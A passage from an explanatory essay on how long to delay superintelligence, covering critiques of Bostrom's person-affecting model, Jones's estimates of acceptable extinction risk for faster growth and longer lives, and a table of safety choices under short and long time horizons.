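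Haggstrom also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent, and argues that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but a patient who refuses surgery decides only for themselves. By Bostrom's own account, old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, so any date forces some people to take a risk that isn't in their interest.

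Several online commenters on the paper argued that existing people care about what happens after they die. One of them adjusted the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 5%, that willingness would justify a delay of more than four years, even if research made no progress. A small amount of concern for the future is therefore enough to change the recommended delay from months to years.

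Bostrom remarks that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people killed. Another reader noticed that the model would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Many people who care only about existing lives would find this monstrous. They can reject it and still keep the short horizon by denying that one person's extra centuries make up for another person's death.

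Readers also pointed out that superintelligence could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death, or give long lives only to a powerful few. Others asked why Bostrom didn't give more weight to anti-ageing medicine or to preserving people's brains after death. He replied that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer, but that very few people choose brain preservation and anti-ageing research has been slow. He also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more complex view.

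### How much risk would a planner accept?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his model, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being must choose between ordinary growth of 2% a year and AI that raises growth to 10%. The answer depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It also depends on whether AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

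| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, with half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, people today have six sevenths of the highest well-being that consumption can give. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives raise it much more, because they offset the risk of death directly. With faster growth alone, the measure would change the planner's decision in the standard example, because a 5% risk is just too high and a 4% risk is acceptable.

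Greater concern for the future can make the planner more or less cautious. In the case with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, Jones lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for more. If AI doesn't affect death rates, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

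The 91% looks surprising beside Bostrom's ten million years because it comes from a different choice. Jones's planner must use AI now or give up longer lives forever. If people could wait fifty years and build a safer system, they would lose only fifty years of those benefits, which hardly matters to someone who counts a very long future. Jones notes that waiting for the risk to fall may be best. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* also has more options than accepting or refusing AI as it is, and would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk.

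### Which choices depend on the horizon?

Suppose a slowdown delayed superintelligence by one year and the risk from AI would otherwise be 5%. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, the slowdown would benefit people alive today if it lowered that risk to about 2.7% or less. To benefit a very long future, it would only have to lower the risk from AI by more than the risk added by other dangers during the extra year. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a reduction of just over a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

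The table compares several choices on the assumption that safe superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years.

| Choice | Counting only present people | Counting a very long future |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $1 billion to lower extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Pause for six months to lower the risk from 5% to 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Build the $10 billion refuge | No | Yes |
| Wait five years to lower the risk from 5% to 4% | No | Yes, if other dangers add less than one percentage point |
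| Launch at a 50% risk that research lowers by only 1% a year | Yes | No, if other dangers are small |

Safety work that needs few resources and short pauses that achieve a lot are worthwhile under both horizons, so people can support them without agreeing on how long humanity will last. But choosing between launching superintelligence this decade and launching a much safer version in fifty years requires deciding whose lives count. If doctors found a way to stop ageing without superintelligence, much of the disagreement over this choice would disappear, because people alive today could also wait for the safer launch.
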